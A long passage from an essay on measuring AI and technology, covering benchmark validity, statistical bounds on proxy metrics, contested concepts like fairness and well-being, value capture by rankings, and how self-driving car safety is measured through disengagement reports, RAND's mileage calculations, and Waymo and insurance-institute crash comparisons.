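The researchers trained a small program for each language model to predict its results. Each program uses a question's ratings, and how hard its answer is to guess, to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They scored these programs by AUROC, which is the chance that a program gives a higher probability to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Pure guessing scores 0.5. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A much larger program that took the questions themselves as input also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and did considerably worse on new benchmarks.

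Even these results are easy to misreport. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and a Llama model on new tasks. The closest figure in the paper is GPT-4o's AUROC, which was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions.

This is a clear improvement on an average score, which gives every question the same chance of success. But the fall to 0.75 is a concern, because buyers often want to know about work that resembles no existing benchmark. The programs also still predict only whether a model will answer a test question correctly. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, is far behind today's best, and Zhou and colleagues accept that they need more questions at level 5 and above. Good prediction also does not prove that each scale measures the ability it is named after.

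### Separating ability from size

A post on the *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this method, which defines abilities in advance, with the more common one of extracting them from test scores afterwards. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to improve the second method. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, hopes that many flawed tests together can give a good estimate of an ability that none of them measures well alone. The usual factor model is:

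B = LF + E

B is a table of scores with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. F contains each model's level on a few hidden abilities, and L shows how much each benchmark depends on each ability. E is error specific to a benchmark, such as the effect of confusing instructions.

The difficulty is that the main "ability" in F, like the common factor in other benchmark scores, may mostly reflect size. In Kearns's data, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for size. An alternative method, observational scaling laws, leaves out E altogether, so the quirks of particular benchmarks end up in its estimates of ability. Kearns's structured capabilities model keeps E and adds size:

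B = L[w log n] + E

Here n is the number of parameters in each model, and w is how strongly each ability grows with the logarithm of size. Models of the same size can still have different estimated abilities, because each estimate also includes a remainder that size doesn't explain.

Scores don't rise with ability in a straight line. They start near the rate for random guessing and level off near 100%. Kearns therefore transforms them first:

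B′ = β + (1/α) log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

In this formula, c is the guessing rate, β is the task's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. The full model uses B′ in place of B.

Kearns fitted the structured model to the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The ordinary factor model produced one dominant ability, which explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest abilities explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Transforming the scores probably made most of the difference, because a version that used the transformed scores without any term for size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns instead credits the separation of size from ability.

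Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. Kearns treated each of the 19 tasks in turn as the new one and estimated abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the new task to fit the relationship between abilities and scores, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model is a reasonable idea but still needs a stronger test. It did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

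Combining tests cancels out only the errors that differ from test to test. All 19 of these tasks were multiple choice, and if that format favours certain models, adding more multiple-choice tasks would not correct for it.

### Why a chain of good proxies can fail

Suppose that, across many chatbots, the medical score has a correlation of 0.7 with how helpful the advice is, and helpfulness has a correlation of 0.7 with patients' later health. The score may still have no correlation with patients' health, so chatbots with higher scores won't necessarily tend to have healthier patients.

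Let M be the metric, C the construct and O the outcome, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If M and C correlate at r, and C and O at s, then M and O each consist of a part that follows C and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

M = rC + √(1 − r²) U

O = sC + √(1 − s²) V

The remainders U and V also have a variance of 1. Multiplying the two equations and taking the average gives:

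corr(M, O) = rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) × corr(U, V)

The correlation between U and V can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between metric and outcome can be as low as rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)). If r and s are both 0.7, this lower bound is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02.

If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between score and health is 0.49. It is lower when something that raises the score also harms the outcome. For example, doctors might give high marks to long answers that cover every possibility, while worried patients stop reading before they reach the instructions. The remainders are unlikely to be exact opposites, which is the worst case, but a correlation of −0.5 between them would still cut the 0.49 by more than half.

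If one measure has a positive correlation r with a second, and the second has a positive correlation s with a third, the first and third are certain to correlate positively only if r² + s² is greater than 1. Two links of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62 between the first measure and the last. Three guarantee only 0.22, and with four the correlation can be negative. This is a problem for anyone who validates one benchmark against another, and that one against expert ratings, hoping the chain will eventually connect to something that matters.

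The solution is to measure the correlation between score and outcome directly, which makes the bound irrelevant. This is often slow and expensive, and for a new system the outcomes may not exist yet. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 31.2% of the papers even compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

### When people disagree about the concept

The main objection to this programme is that a metric can't be validated until people agree on what it should measure. If patients and doctors mean different things by "helpful", there is no single quality for a score to track, and evidence that satisfies one group may be irrelevant to the other.

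Social scientists and philosophers don't fully agree about validity either. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three influential accounts. In the first, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs, and researchers test whether their measurements show those relations. In the second, Messick's, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions behind an interpretation of the scores. The third requires that the construct really exist and help to cause the scores. Helpfulness seems unlikely to meet this third requirement, because it appears to be a judgement about advice rather than a cause of it.

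Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that some researchers call a measure valid only if there is a single understanding of the concept it measures. They prefer a weaker rule, that evaluators must say which understanding they are measuring. Their main example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

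A tool can be fair to two groups by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose police rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A tool rates 40 people in the first group as high risk, and police rearrest 30 of them. It rates 16 in the second group as high risk, and police rearrest 12. The high-risk rating is correct 75% of the time in both groups. But among people police did not rearrest, the tool wrongly rated 20% of the first group as high risk (10 of 50) and 5% of the second (4 of 80). Researchers have shown that when rearrest rates differ between groups, a system like COMPAS can't be equal in both respects.

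Stating both definitions shows that the choice between the two kinds of equality depends on values, so better data would not settle which is fair. The same approach could work for medical advice. Patients and doctors could each define good advice, and the health service could score every chatbot on both definitions. If the same chatbot came first on both, the disagreement would not affect the choice. Otherwise the service would have to decide whose definition should count for more.

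I think this reply refutes the claim that nobody can validly measure a contested concept, because evaluators can state one version of the concept and validate a measure of that version.

Better measurement does less for people who have no say in how the concept being measured is defined. Wallach and colleagues warn that members of a group may feel excluded if evaluators write the definition without them, even if they ask for the group's views later.

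## The case that what matters escapes technical metrics

People who want to repair metrics ask evaluators to state which version of a contested concept they measure. Sceptics think this concedes most of the argument. If the choice of version decides the result, the important decision was made before any measuring began, and better samples or statistics can't improve it. Sceptics also argue that people ask about much more than a system's performance, and that metrics change what people want and who gets to decide. These arguments need separate answers, because some may be right and others wrong.

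### Success as a contested concept

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, asks readers to imagine a championship in a game something like skittles. Each team has its own style of bowling, with one relying on speed, for example, and another on direction. There are no points or official judges. The champions are the team that plays best, and every team's supporters think theirs does. They disagree about both who is winning and what winning consists of. At any moment, the team with the largest and loudest following is the "effective champions", but the other supporters still believe their own team deserves the title.

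Gallie thought that the concepts of art, democracy and social justice work in much the same way. His seven conditions for such concepts include the following five. The concept must express approval of an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. What counts as achieving it must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. People must also know that others use the concept differently, and defend their own use against them.

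These five conditions don't rule out simple confusion, in which people use one word for two things. So Gallie added two more. The rivals must all look back to a shared model, as many political movements look back to the French Revolution, and their competition must plausibly help sustain or improve the achievement.

The success of a robotaxi seems to meet the first five conditions. It involves safety, cost, access and effects on jobs, and people rank these differently. A shared model is harder to find. People arguing about whether a language model is a competent lawyer can draw on a long tradition of argument about good lawyers, but there is no admired robotaxi of the past. Some disputes about AI may therefore come from confusion. If an engineer calls the robotaxi a success because it rarely crashes, and a taxi driver calls it a failure because it took his job, they may just be answering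 different questions. Two separate measures would then end the argument, but they wouldn't end it if both people are making claims about what good transport is.

Contested concepts also appear in ordinary scientific findings. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a finding a mixed claim if it asserts a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables depends on a value judgement. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Some psychologists define well-being as a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, some as satisfaction with one's life, and others as functioning well, for instance by being competent and having good relationships.

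The definition of well-being limits what researchers can find. Those who measure only feelings can't discover that a tortured artist's life is going well, and those who measure only satisfaction can't discover the same about a constant complainer. The definition can also change the advice a government gets. Alexandrova cites a study by Kahneman and Deaton, which reported that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. On those results, whether economic growth promotes well-being depends on the definition. She worries that researchers will impose definitions that the people they study have good reason to reject, or won't notice that they have chosen one. She was told of a British Treasury economist who insisted that evaluation simply means cost-benefit analysis.

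Evaluators therefore can't avoid value judgements, but many conclusions are the same whichever judgement they make. Gallie accepted that "some of our moral appraisals command universal assent". Even in his championship example, a team needs a minimum number of successes before anyone can admire its style.

Suppose a city compares three fleets of robotaxis that have driven the same distance on similar streets:

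| Fleet | Passengers injured | Pedestrians injured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

Fleet C is the safest however much importance people attach to each kind of injury. Comparing A with B is harder. A has fewer injuries in total (80 against 100), but some people would give more weight to pedestrians, who never agreed to the risk. If an injury to a pedestrian counts w times as much as an injury to a passenger, the two fleets are equally safe when

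20 + 60w = 80 + 20w

which gives w = 1.5. Fleet A is safer for anyone who sets w below 1.5, and fleet B for anyone who sets it higher. The counts don't supply the weight, but they turn a general quarrel about safety into a fairly precise question. They also show that people who disagree about the weight may still agree about the fleets, for instance if one person sets it at 2 and another at 5.

Alexandrova similarly recommends that researchers find out whether their result holds on all the main definitions before arguing about which one is right. She hopes that measures of child well-being pass this test, because they try to capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people, and every major theory values those. But the check covers only the definitions researchers think to include. Alexandrova points out that other traditions define well-being as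 knowledge of God or as a meditative state, and nobody can test every possibility. The method should work best for concepts with few rival versions. Gallie thought social justice had only two, one based on merit and the other on providing a decent life for everyone who cooperates, whereas art and democracy had indefinitely many.

Evidence can also change minds in a dispute that it can't settle. Gallie describes a wavering supporter who watches a rival team play superbly and changes sides. Committed supporters of other teams don't switch, but they can recognise the performance as a point in the rival's favour. Similarly, someone who opposes robotaxis mainly because they seem dangerous has good reason to reconsider if the crash rate is low. Someone who opposes them because of jobs may reasonably hold firm, but should admit that keeping human drivers would mean more injuries.

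### What people ask besides performance

Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, studied what people want to know when they ask whether a self-driving car is safe. For research published in 2021, his team interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. He also drew on a public dialogue that Britain's transport department helped to commission. The organisers chose 150 people to reflect the diversity of the population and brought them together in five places over three weekends.

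Stilgoe found two competing accounts of safety among the experts. In one, which he calls "safety-in-numbers", human drivers cause a known amount of harm, self-driving cars should cause less, and developers need statistics to show it. One AI researcher expected the cars to become three, five and then ten times safer than people, until governments eventually made them compulsory.

Supporters of "safety-by-design" are more likely to have worked on other complex systems that can kill people. They see a prototype self-driving car as a heavy robot moving fast through surroundings nobody controls, and ask what happens when a component fails, which conditions the car can handle, and why it makes its decisions. One thought that no engineer could take personal responsibility for a neural network whose decisions nobody can explain. An AI specialist at a start-up replied that people take vaccines on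 statistical evidence without understanding them. People can reasonably do that, but regulators also supervise vaccine trials in stages before most people get the vaccine. Stilgoe discusses a proposal to approve self-driving cars in a similar way.

Understanding how a car works is useful partly because it helps predict how the car will perform in untested conditions, so a defender of metrics can accept much of safety-by-design as better evidence about performance. The public's concerns are harder to treat as questions about performance. One woman asked how she could be sure of her safety late at night in a shared car with no driver. Other people worried about jobs, the future of public transport, and whether they would still be free to drive. One participant accepted that society would learn from accidents, but didn't want it to learn from accidents involving their own family. The participants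 broadly supported the technology on conditions that included widely shared benefits and clear accountability as well as proof of safety.

Stilgoe concludes that "How safe is safe enough?" leads to the questions "safe enough for what?" and "safe enough for whom?" People might accept a risk from a shuttle that serves a whole city and refuse the same risk from luxury cars that only the rich can use. Only one of the experts he interviewed explicitly connected risk with the unequal distribution of benefits.

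The dialogue is good evidence of which questions occur to people who have time to think. It is weaker evidence of how much those questions would matter to them in practice, because the meetings took place in 2018 and 2019, when hardly any of the participants could have used a driverless taxi. Spending on safety is firmer evidence that people care about more than the number of deaths. By one estimate that Stilgoe cites, British train operators are willing to spend tens of millions of pounds per life saved. Affordable technology for safer cars lacks investment, although cars are far more dangerous than trains. People seem much less willing to accept risks from transport that they feel they don't control. A defender of metrics could call this a mistake because the same money would save more lives on the roads, but only by assuming that nothing except the number of lives should count, which is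 the point in dispute.

Stilgoe has since proposed a broader test for AI in general, named after Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who built an early chatbot in the 1960s and later became a critic of his own field. Stilgoe's *We need a Weizenbaum test for AI* (*Science*, 2023) takes up two of Weizenbaum's questions about technology: "Is it good? Do we need it?" IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3* (2023) lists the test's six questions. They ask who will benefit, who will bear the costs, and what the technology will mean for future generations. They also ask how it will affect economies, international security and people's sense of what it is to be human, whether it is reversible, and what limits society should place on it.

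In August 2026 *Science* published another proposal, "The next Turing tests", by Jose Hernandez-Orallo and six colleagues. They argue that people still judge AI by how closely it resembles a human, although researchers largely gave up Turing's imitation test years ago. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre to which one of the seven belongs, explains the three standpoints they would use instead. Diversity concerns whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. Partnership concerns whether working with it empowers people or leaves them dependent and less skilled. Systemicity concerns whether using it benefits society overall, including non-users and over the long term. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports that speakers at a Cambridge conference on the same theme also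 wanted tests of the processes behind a model's behaviour, which is much what the safety-by-design engineers want for cars.

People can answer such broad questions to suit themselves. A company can say that robotaxis will benefit blind passengers and everyone who avoids a crash, while a taxi drivers' union can say that its members will bear the costs. Both answers may be true. But the six questions don't specify how large a benefit has to be, who should check the answers, or which answers would count against the technology.

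Many of these questions become more useful when paired with a measure. Researchers could count assaults in shared cars at night, compare waiting times in rich and poor districts, or track what former taxi drivers earn two years later. To study partnership, they could test whether doctors who have used a diagnostic tool for a year do worse without it. Much of what current metrics miss could therefore still be measured, and critics of metrics should be allies with the people who want to repair them on these points.

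A survey can measure how many people are willing to share the road with experimental cars, but not whether it is fair to expose those who are unwilling. To judge whether a system benefits society overall, an evaluator has to set some people's gains against other people's losses. This is the same problem as weighing injuries to passengers against injuries to pedestrians, but with many more kinds of harm and benefit.

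### How metrics change what people value

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped operas and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached the day's step target on their Fitbits. He doubts that they ever decided steps were more important than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

Nguyen calls this value capture. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution, or something else in their surroundings, offers a simplified version of those values, often as a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate their decisions, though they haven't adapted it to their own circumstances.

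His main example comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Some schools used to concentrate on academic research, others on corporate law or on serving their local communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Then the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools. Most applicants came to treat the highest-ranked school as the best, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions to improve their rankings.

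In Nguyen's account, schools lost donations and applicants when they fell in the ranking, so administrators had a reason to chase it even if their own values stayed the same. Many applicants, by contrast, seem to have adopted the ranking as their own goal. Value capture can also be partial. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her papers by its citation count. Similarly, an AI researcher who wants to build useful systems could come to judge a day's work by a benchmark score.

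Warnings don't reliably prevent this. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how much the ranking oversimplified. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, most people ignored the report. Governments became intent on rising in the ranking, although doing so brought no concrete reward. Evaluators who hope to deal with contested concepts by writing out their definitions may find that this is not enough, because many people will see only the number.

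### Who sets the terms

In 2021 Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that researchers treat AI benchmark scores as evidence of general ability, although every benchmark reflects the situation and priorities of the people who made it. Scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, which is some evidence that they measure general ability, but the benchmarks can still share the same gaps. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men or Western places. Because data is expensive, developers whose models are evaluated on such benchmarks have little reason to pay for data about the people and places they underrepresent.

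Branford and Kraft also argue that benchmarking fits four of political philosopher Iris Marion Young's five "faces of oppression". One is exploitation, because researchers everywhere work to raise scores on shared tests while a few rich companies turn most of the gains into products and prestige. Another is marginalisation, which affects researchers who can't afford enough computing power or who work on languages missing from popular benchmarks.

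A third is powerlessness, which here means taking part without authority over the terms. Branford and Kraft apply it to skilled researchers who have to compete on tests they didn't choose, and to members of the public who have to take scores on trust. The last is cultural imperialism, in which one group's standards pass for neutral ones. Their example is research on toxic language, much of which relied on a single automated scoring tool, and therefore on one contestable idea of what counts as toxic. They think the harm comes from many individually defensible choices, so they don't accuse most researchers of wrongdoing.

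Powerlessness is the most convincing of the four charges, because even a perfectly valid benchmark can leave most of the people it affects with no say in what it measures. Exploitation seems to fit the badly paid workers who write and label test questions better than it fits researchers at less famous laboratories. Branford and Kraft also don't compare AI with a similar field that manages without benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much of the concentration of power comes from benchmarks and how much from the price of computing. And they go too far in claiming that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and keep outsiders from taking part. Shared tests can also work against the powerful, as in 1987, when simple methods matched the most advanced systems on the American military's speech recognition benchmark.

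Nguyen's account suggests one answer to the worry about values. He doesn't object to people using a metric as a tool if they keep checking it against what they really want. Someone who wants to feel healthier might follow a step count for a few months, then drop the target if they don't feel any better. An applicant who hopes to reform immigration law might consult law school rankings, because a prestigious degree brings influence, but still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism well. A hospital could use a benchmark to choose a chatbot and later ask whether its patients are better off. This checking is harder for an institution than for one person, since the staff who remember what the metric was for may leave.

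Abolishing a metric also has a drawback, because someone still has to make the decision, and outsiders may find that person's judgement harder to examine than a formula. In Gallie's championship, which has no points system, the effective champions are the team with the most and loudest supporters. Before the law school rankings, an applicant from a family of lawyers could probably find out much more about the schools than one who knew no lawyers. Branford and Kraft accept that nobody has found a better alternative to benchmarks. Part of their case also depends on measurement, since the evidence of bias came from systematically examining the contents of 20 benchmarks.

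Some metrics can make disagreements about values easier to see. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, built a benchmark from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion, family and freedom. Johnson compared the probabilities that a language model gave to the possible answers with the spread of answers in each country, rather than marking answers right or wrong. On a question about having gay neighbours, the model was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. Because wording can affect such results, Johnson averaged over several versions of each question. People must still decide which country, if any, the model ought to resemble.

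### Choosing which outcomes count

The sceptics are still right that a metric can't settle which outcomes should count. The philosopher Ernest Nagel hoped to keep such choices out of science. As Alexandrova applies his view, researchers should make only conditional claims, such as that one fleet is safer than another if safety means fewer injuries per mile. Philosophers or voters would then decide what safety should mean.

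Alexandrova objects that value judgements come up throughout a study, not only when researchers define their terms, and that researchers learn about values from facts. For example, psychologists who knew the long-term consequences of divorce came to see it as an opportunity for growth as well as a loss, and this changed what they thought worth measuring. Similarly, an evaluator who reads incident reports might find that a robotaxi had blocked an ambulance. This would not change the crash rate, but it would give the evaluator good reason to start counting delays to ambulances. Alexandrova would involve scientists, officials and the people affected in such choices.

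Facts can inform these choices, but people still have to make them. The city with the three fleets might try to avoid choosing a weight by surveying people on how much worse it is to injure a pedestrian than a passenger. If the average answer were 1.8, fleet B would rank above fleet A. But someone would have decided to use the average, and to give robotaxi riders the same say as people who only walk past the cars. The city could run a second survey about whose answers should count, but it would first have to decide whom to ask.

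## Does distance between incidents show that a self-driving car is safe?

A city can compare self-driving fleets by the injuries they cause only after the cars have driven far enough for injuries to occur. Most self-driving cars of the 2010s had not, so people often compared companies by an easier measure, the distance their test cars drove between disengagements (moments when a car leaves automated mode or its safety driver takes over). Waymo's fleet has since driven far enough for researchers to compare crashes, but the result still depends on what they count as a crash and which human drivers they use as the baseline.

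### Miles per disengagement

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report their miles and disengagements every year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Claims Journal (2020) described the reports as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, though some of the companies filing them questioned their value. Anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements and rank the companies. For the year to November 2020, Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, put Waymo first with 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, second with 28,520.

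Under the definition in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the driver to take over immediately. Companies had to decide which takeovers qualified, so the count relied heavily on judgement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the result a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. A nervous safety driver could also make good software look bad by taking over unnecessarily.

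Companies could also raise their miles per disengagement by testing on easier roads. Suppose the same software needs help once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 50,000 miles in a quiet suburb. A company that does 90% of its testing in the centre will report about 1,100 miles per disengagement. If it does only 10% there, it will report about 8,500. The second figure is almost eight times higher, although the software is the same, and the company has probably learned less from its testing.

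This makes changes from year to year hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, treated a fall in Nuro's figure from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025 as a bad sign. Nuro's software may have got worse, or the company may have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. It also never required them for cars operating under a deployment permit, so they did not cover commercial robotaxi services.

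Three years after Cruise nearly matched Waymo, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian about 6 metres after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Disengagement counts were poorly suited to predict the dragging, because a safety driver would probably have kept the car still. The crash does not prove that Cruise's cars crashed more often than Waymo's.

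On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules that dropped the reports. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary takeovers. The replacements are in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Measure | What counts | Who reports it |
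| --- | --- | --- |
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a person in the driver's seat takes over | Companies testing with a safety driver, and deployed cars that need a person ready to take over |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless test cars and deployed robotaxis |
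| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph (56 km/h) or more | Test cars, and companies first applying to deploy |
| Miles driven | Distance in automated mode | Test cars and deployed cars |

A deployed robotaxi fleet such as Waymo's has to report immobilisations and miles every quarter, but not hard braking. All companies must also report crashes. They can't leave out a system failure just because a simulation predicted that no crash would have followed. But each company still decides whether a malfunction caused a takeover, so their counts may remain hard to compare.

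### How far a fleet must drive

In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety by its record on deaths. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate of R per mile, the chance that a fleet drives n miles without one is:

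e^(−Rn)

The longer the record without a death, the less likely it would be at the human rate, and the stronger the evidence that the fleet's true rate is no higher. For a confidence of C, the fleet must drive until this chance falls to 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

Dividing −ln(0.05), which is about 3, by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives the death-free distance needed for 95% confidence. The result is 275 million miles, or about 442 million kilometres. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, and none about one time in 20.

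The leading developer had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet that injured nobody would need only 3.9 million miles to show, with the same confidence, that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. Any injury or death raises the required mileage. A fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and a fleet with two would need about 578 million.

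Showing that a fleet is modestly safer than human drivers takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show this for a fleet with 20% fewer deaths. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the fleet about 44. A count of 44 has a standard deviation of about 6.6 (its square root), so the gap of 11 is about 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence that the fleet is better. The paper objects that such estimates assume a bell curve, which fits poorly when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

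Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that two pairs of researchers had studied the problem in aerospace almost 25 years before RAND did.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for software. A company may update its cars many times over 275 million miles, and an update can introduce the same fault into every car at once. Miles driven with old software are therefore weaker evidence about the new version. Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes per version for a useful comparison.

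### Leading and lagging measures

A regulator has to decide whether to allow driverless cars before they have driven hundreds of millions of miles. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a later RAND report that Uber requested, therefore distinguishes between lagging and leading measures. Lagging measures count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, injuries, deaths and repair costs. Leading measures count behaviour that is supposed to predict harm, such as traffic violations, disengagements and poor "roadmanship", the report's term for a combined measure of driving ability.

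Leading events are more frequent, so differences between fleets appear after fewer miles. But a leading measure is a proxy, useful only if it predicts harm. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also want measures to be feasible to collect, reliable and hard to manipulate. Disengagements were feasible to collect but unreliable.

Hard braking is a more promising proxy, because the driver behind may hit a car that brakes for no reason. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also describes a federal investigation of Cruise for inappropriate hard braking, which ended in 2024 after the company recalled its software.

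Hard braking can be the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. California's new reports must therefore record what triggered the braking, and one of the options is "no recognized object". A regulator could count the cases with that label separately and check whether fleets that have many of them later have more rear-end crashes. The reports are probably too new for anyone to have done this, and a convincing test may take years because so few companies operate driverless fleets.

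### Three serious crashes

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 are almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. The company considers this too little to compare deaths statistically, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It reports 95% fewer crashes in this combined category (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

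Waymo's cars had 55 fewer crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8% before rounding. The expected number was therefore about 58 (55 divided by 0.948), and the cars had about 3.

With so few crashes, luck matters a lot. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, a count of 3 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the human baseline of 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The size of the remaining risk is very uncertain, since the top of the interval is 14 times the bottom, but even the top is much lower than the human baseline.

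Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious. If it can't get a report in time, it marks the crash as unknown, so the count may be slightly too low. Two more crashes would lower the reduction to 91%. But Waymo doesn't adjust here for serious crashes that human drivers fail to report, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

The results for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes in Los Angeles, so zero is impressive. In Atlanta they would have had only about two, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

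Counting less serious injuries reduces the role of luck but requires more assumptions. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected from the human baseline, a reduction of 82%. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%. But the baseline includes an adjustment for unreported crashes, and without it the reduction would be 74%. Uncertainty about how many crashes human drivers leave unreported therefore affects this estimate more than chance variation in Waymo's crash count.

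### The insurance institute's comparison

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. They counted crashes that a person would normally report to police, whether or not anyone was hurt. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 of these in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles (one every 1.26 million kilometres). Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles (one every 396,000 kilometres). Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

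| City | Waymo crashes | Kilometres per crash, Waymo | Kilometres per crash, people | Waymo's crash rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 31 | 1,460,000 | 348,000 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1,030,000 | 671,000 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1,390,000 | 401,000 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 447,000 | 462,000 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1,260,000 | 396,000 | 68% lower |

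Two crashes in Austin are too few to show whether the cars crash less often than human drivers. Their true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. The 25 crashes in San Francisco are consistent with a rate about 4% to 58% lower than the human rate.

The distance between crashes is easy to picture but can mislead when people compare improvements. Increasing it from 250,000 to 500,000 miles prevents two crashes per million miles. Increasing it by the same amount, from 750,000 to 1 million miles, prevents only a third of a crash per million miles. Waymo recommends reporting crashes per mile for this reason.

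The two organisations differ most over San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the institute found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Part of the difference comes from the type of crash counted. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' figures imply a 76% reduction, though this is based on only five crashes.

The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo weights its baseline by district and adjusts it for unreported injuries. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and they cover the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's baseline is probably a better match for the streets its cars use, but Teoh and colleagues' is simpler and easier to check.

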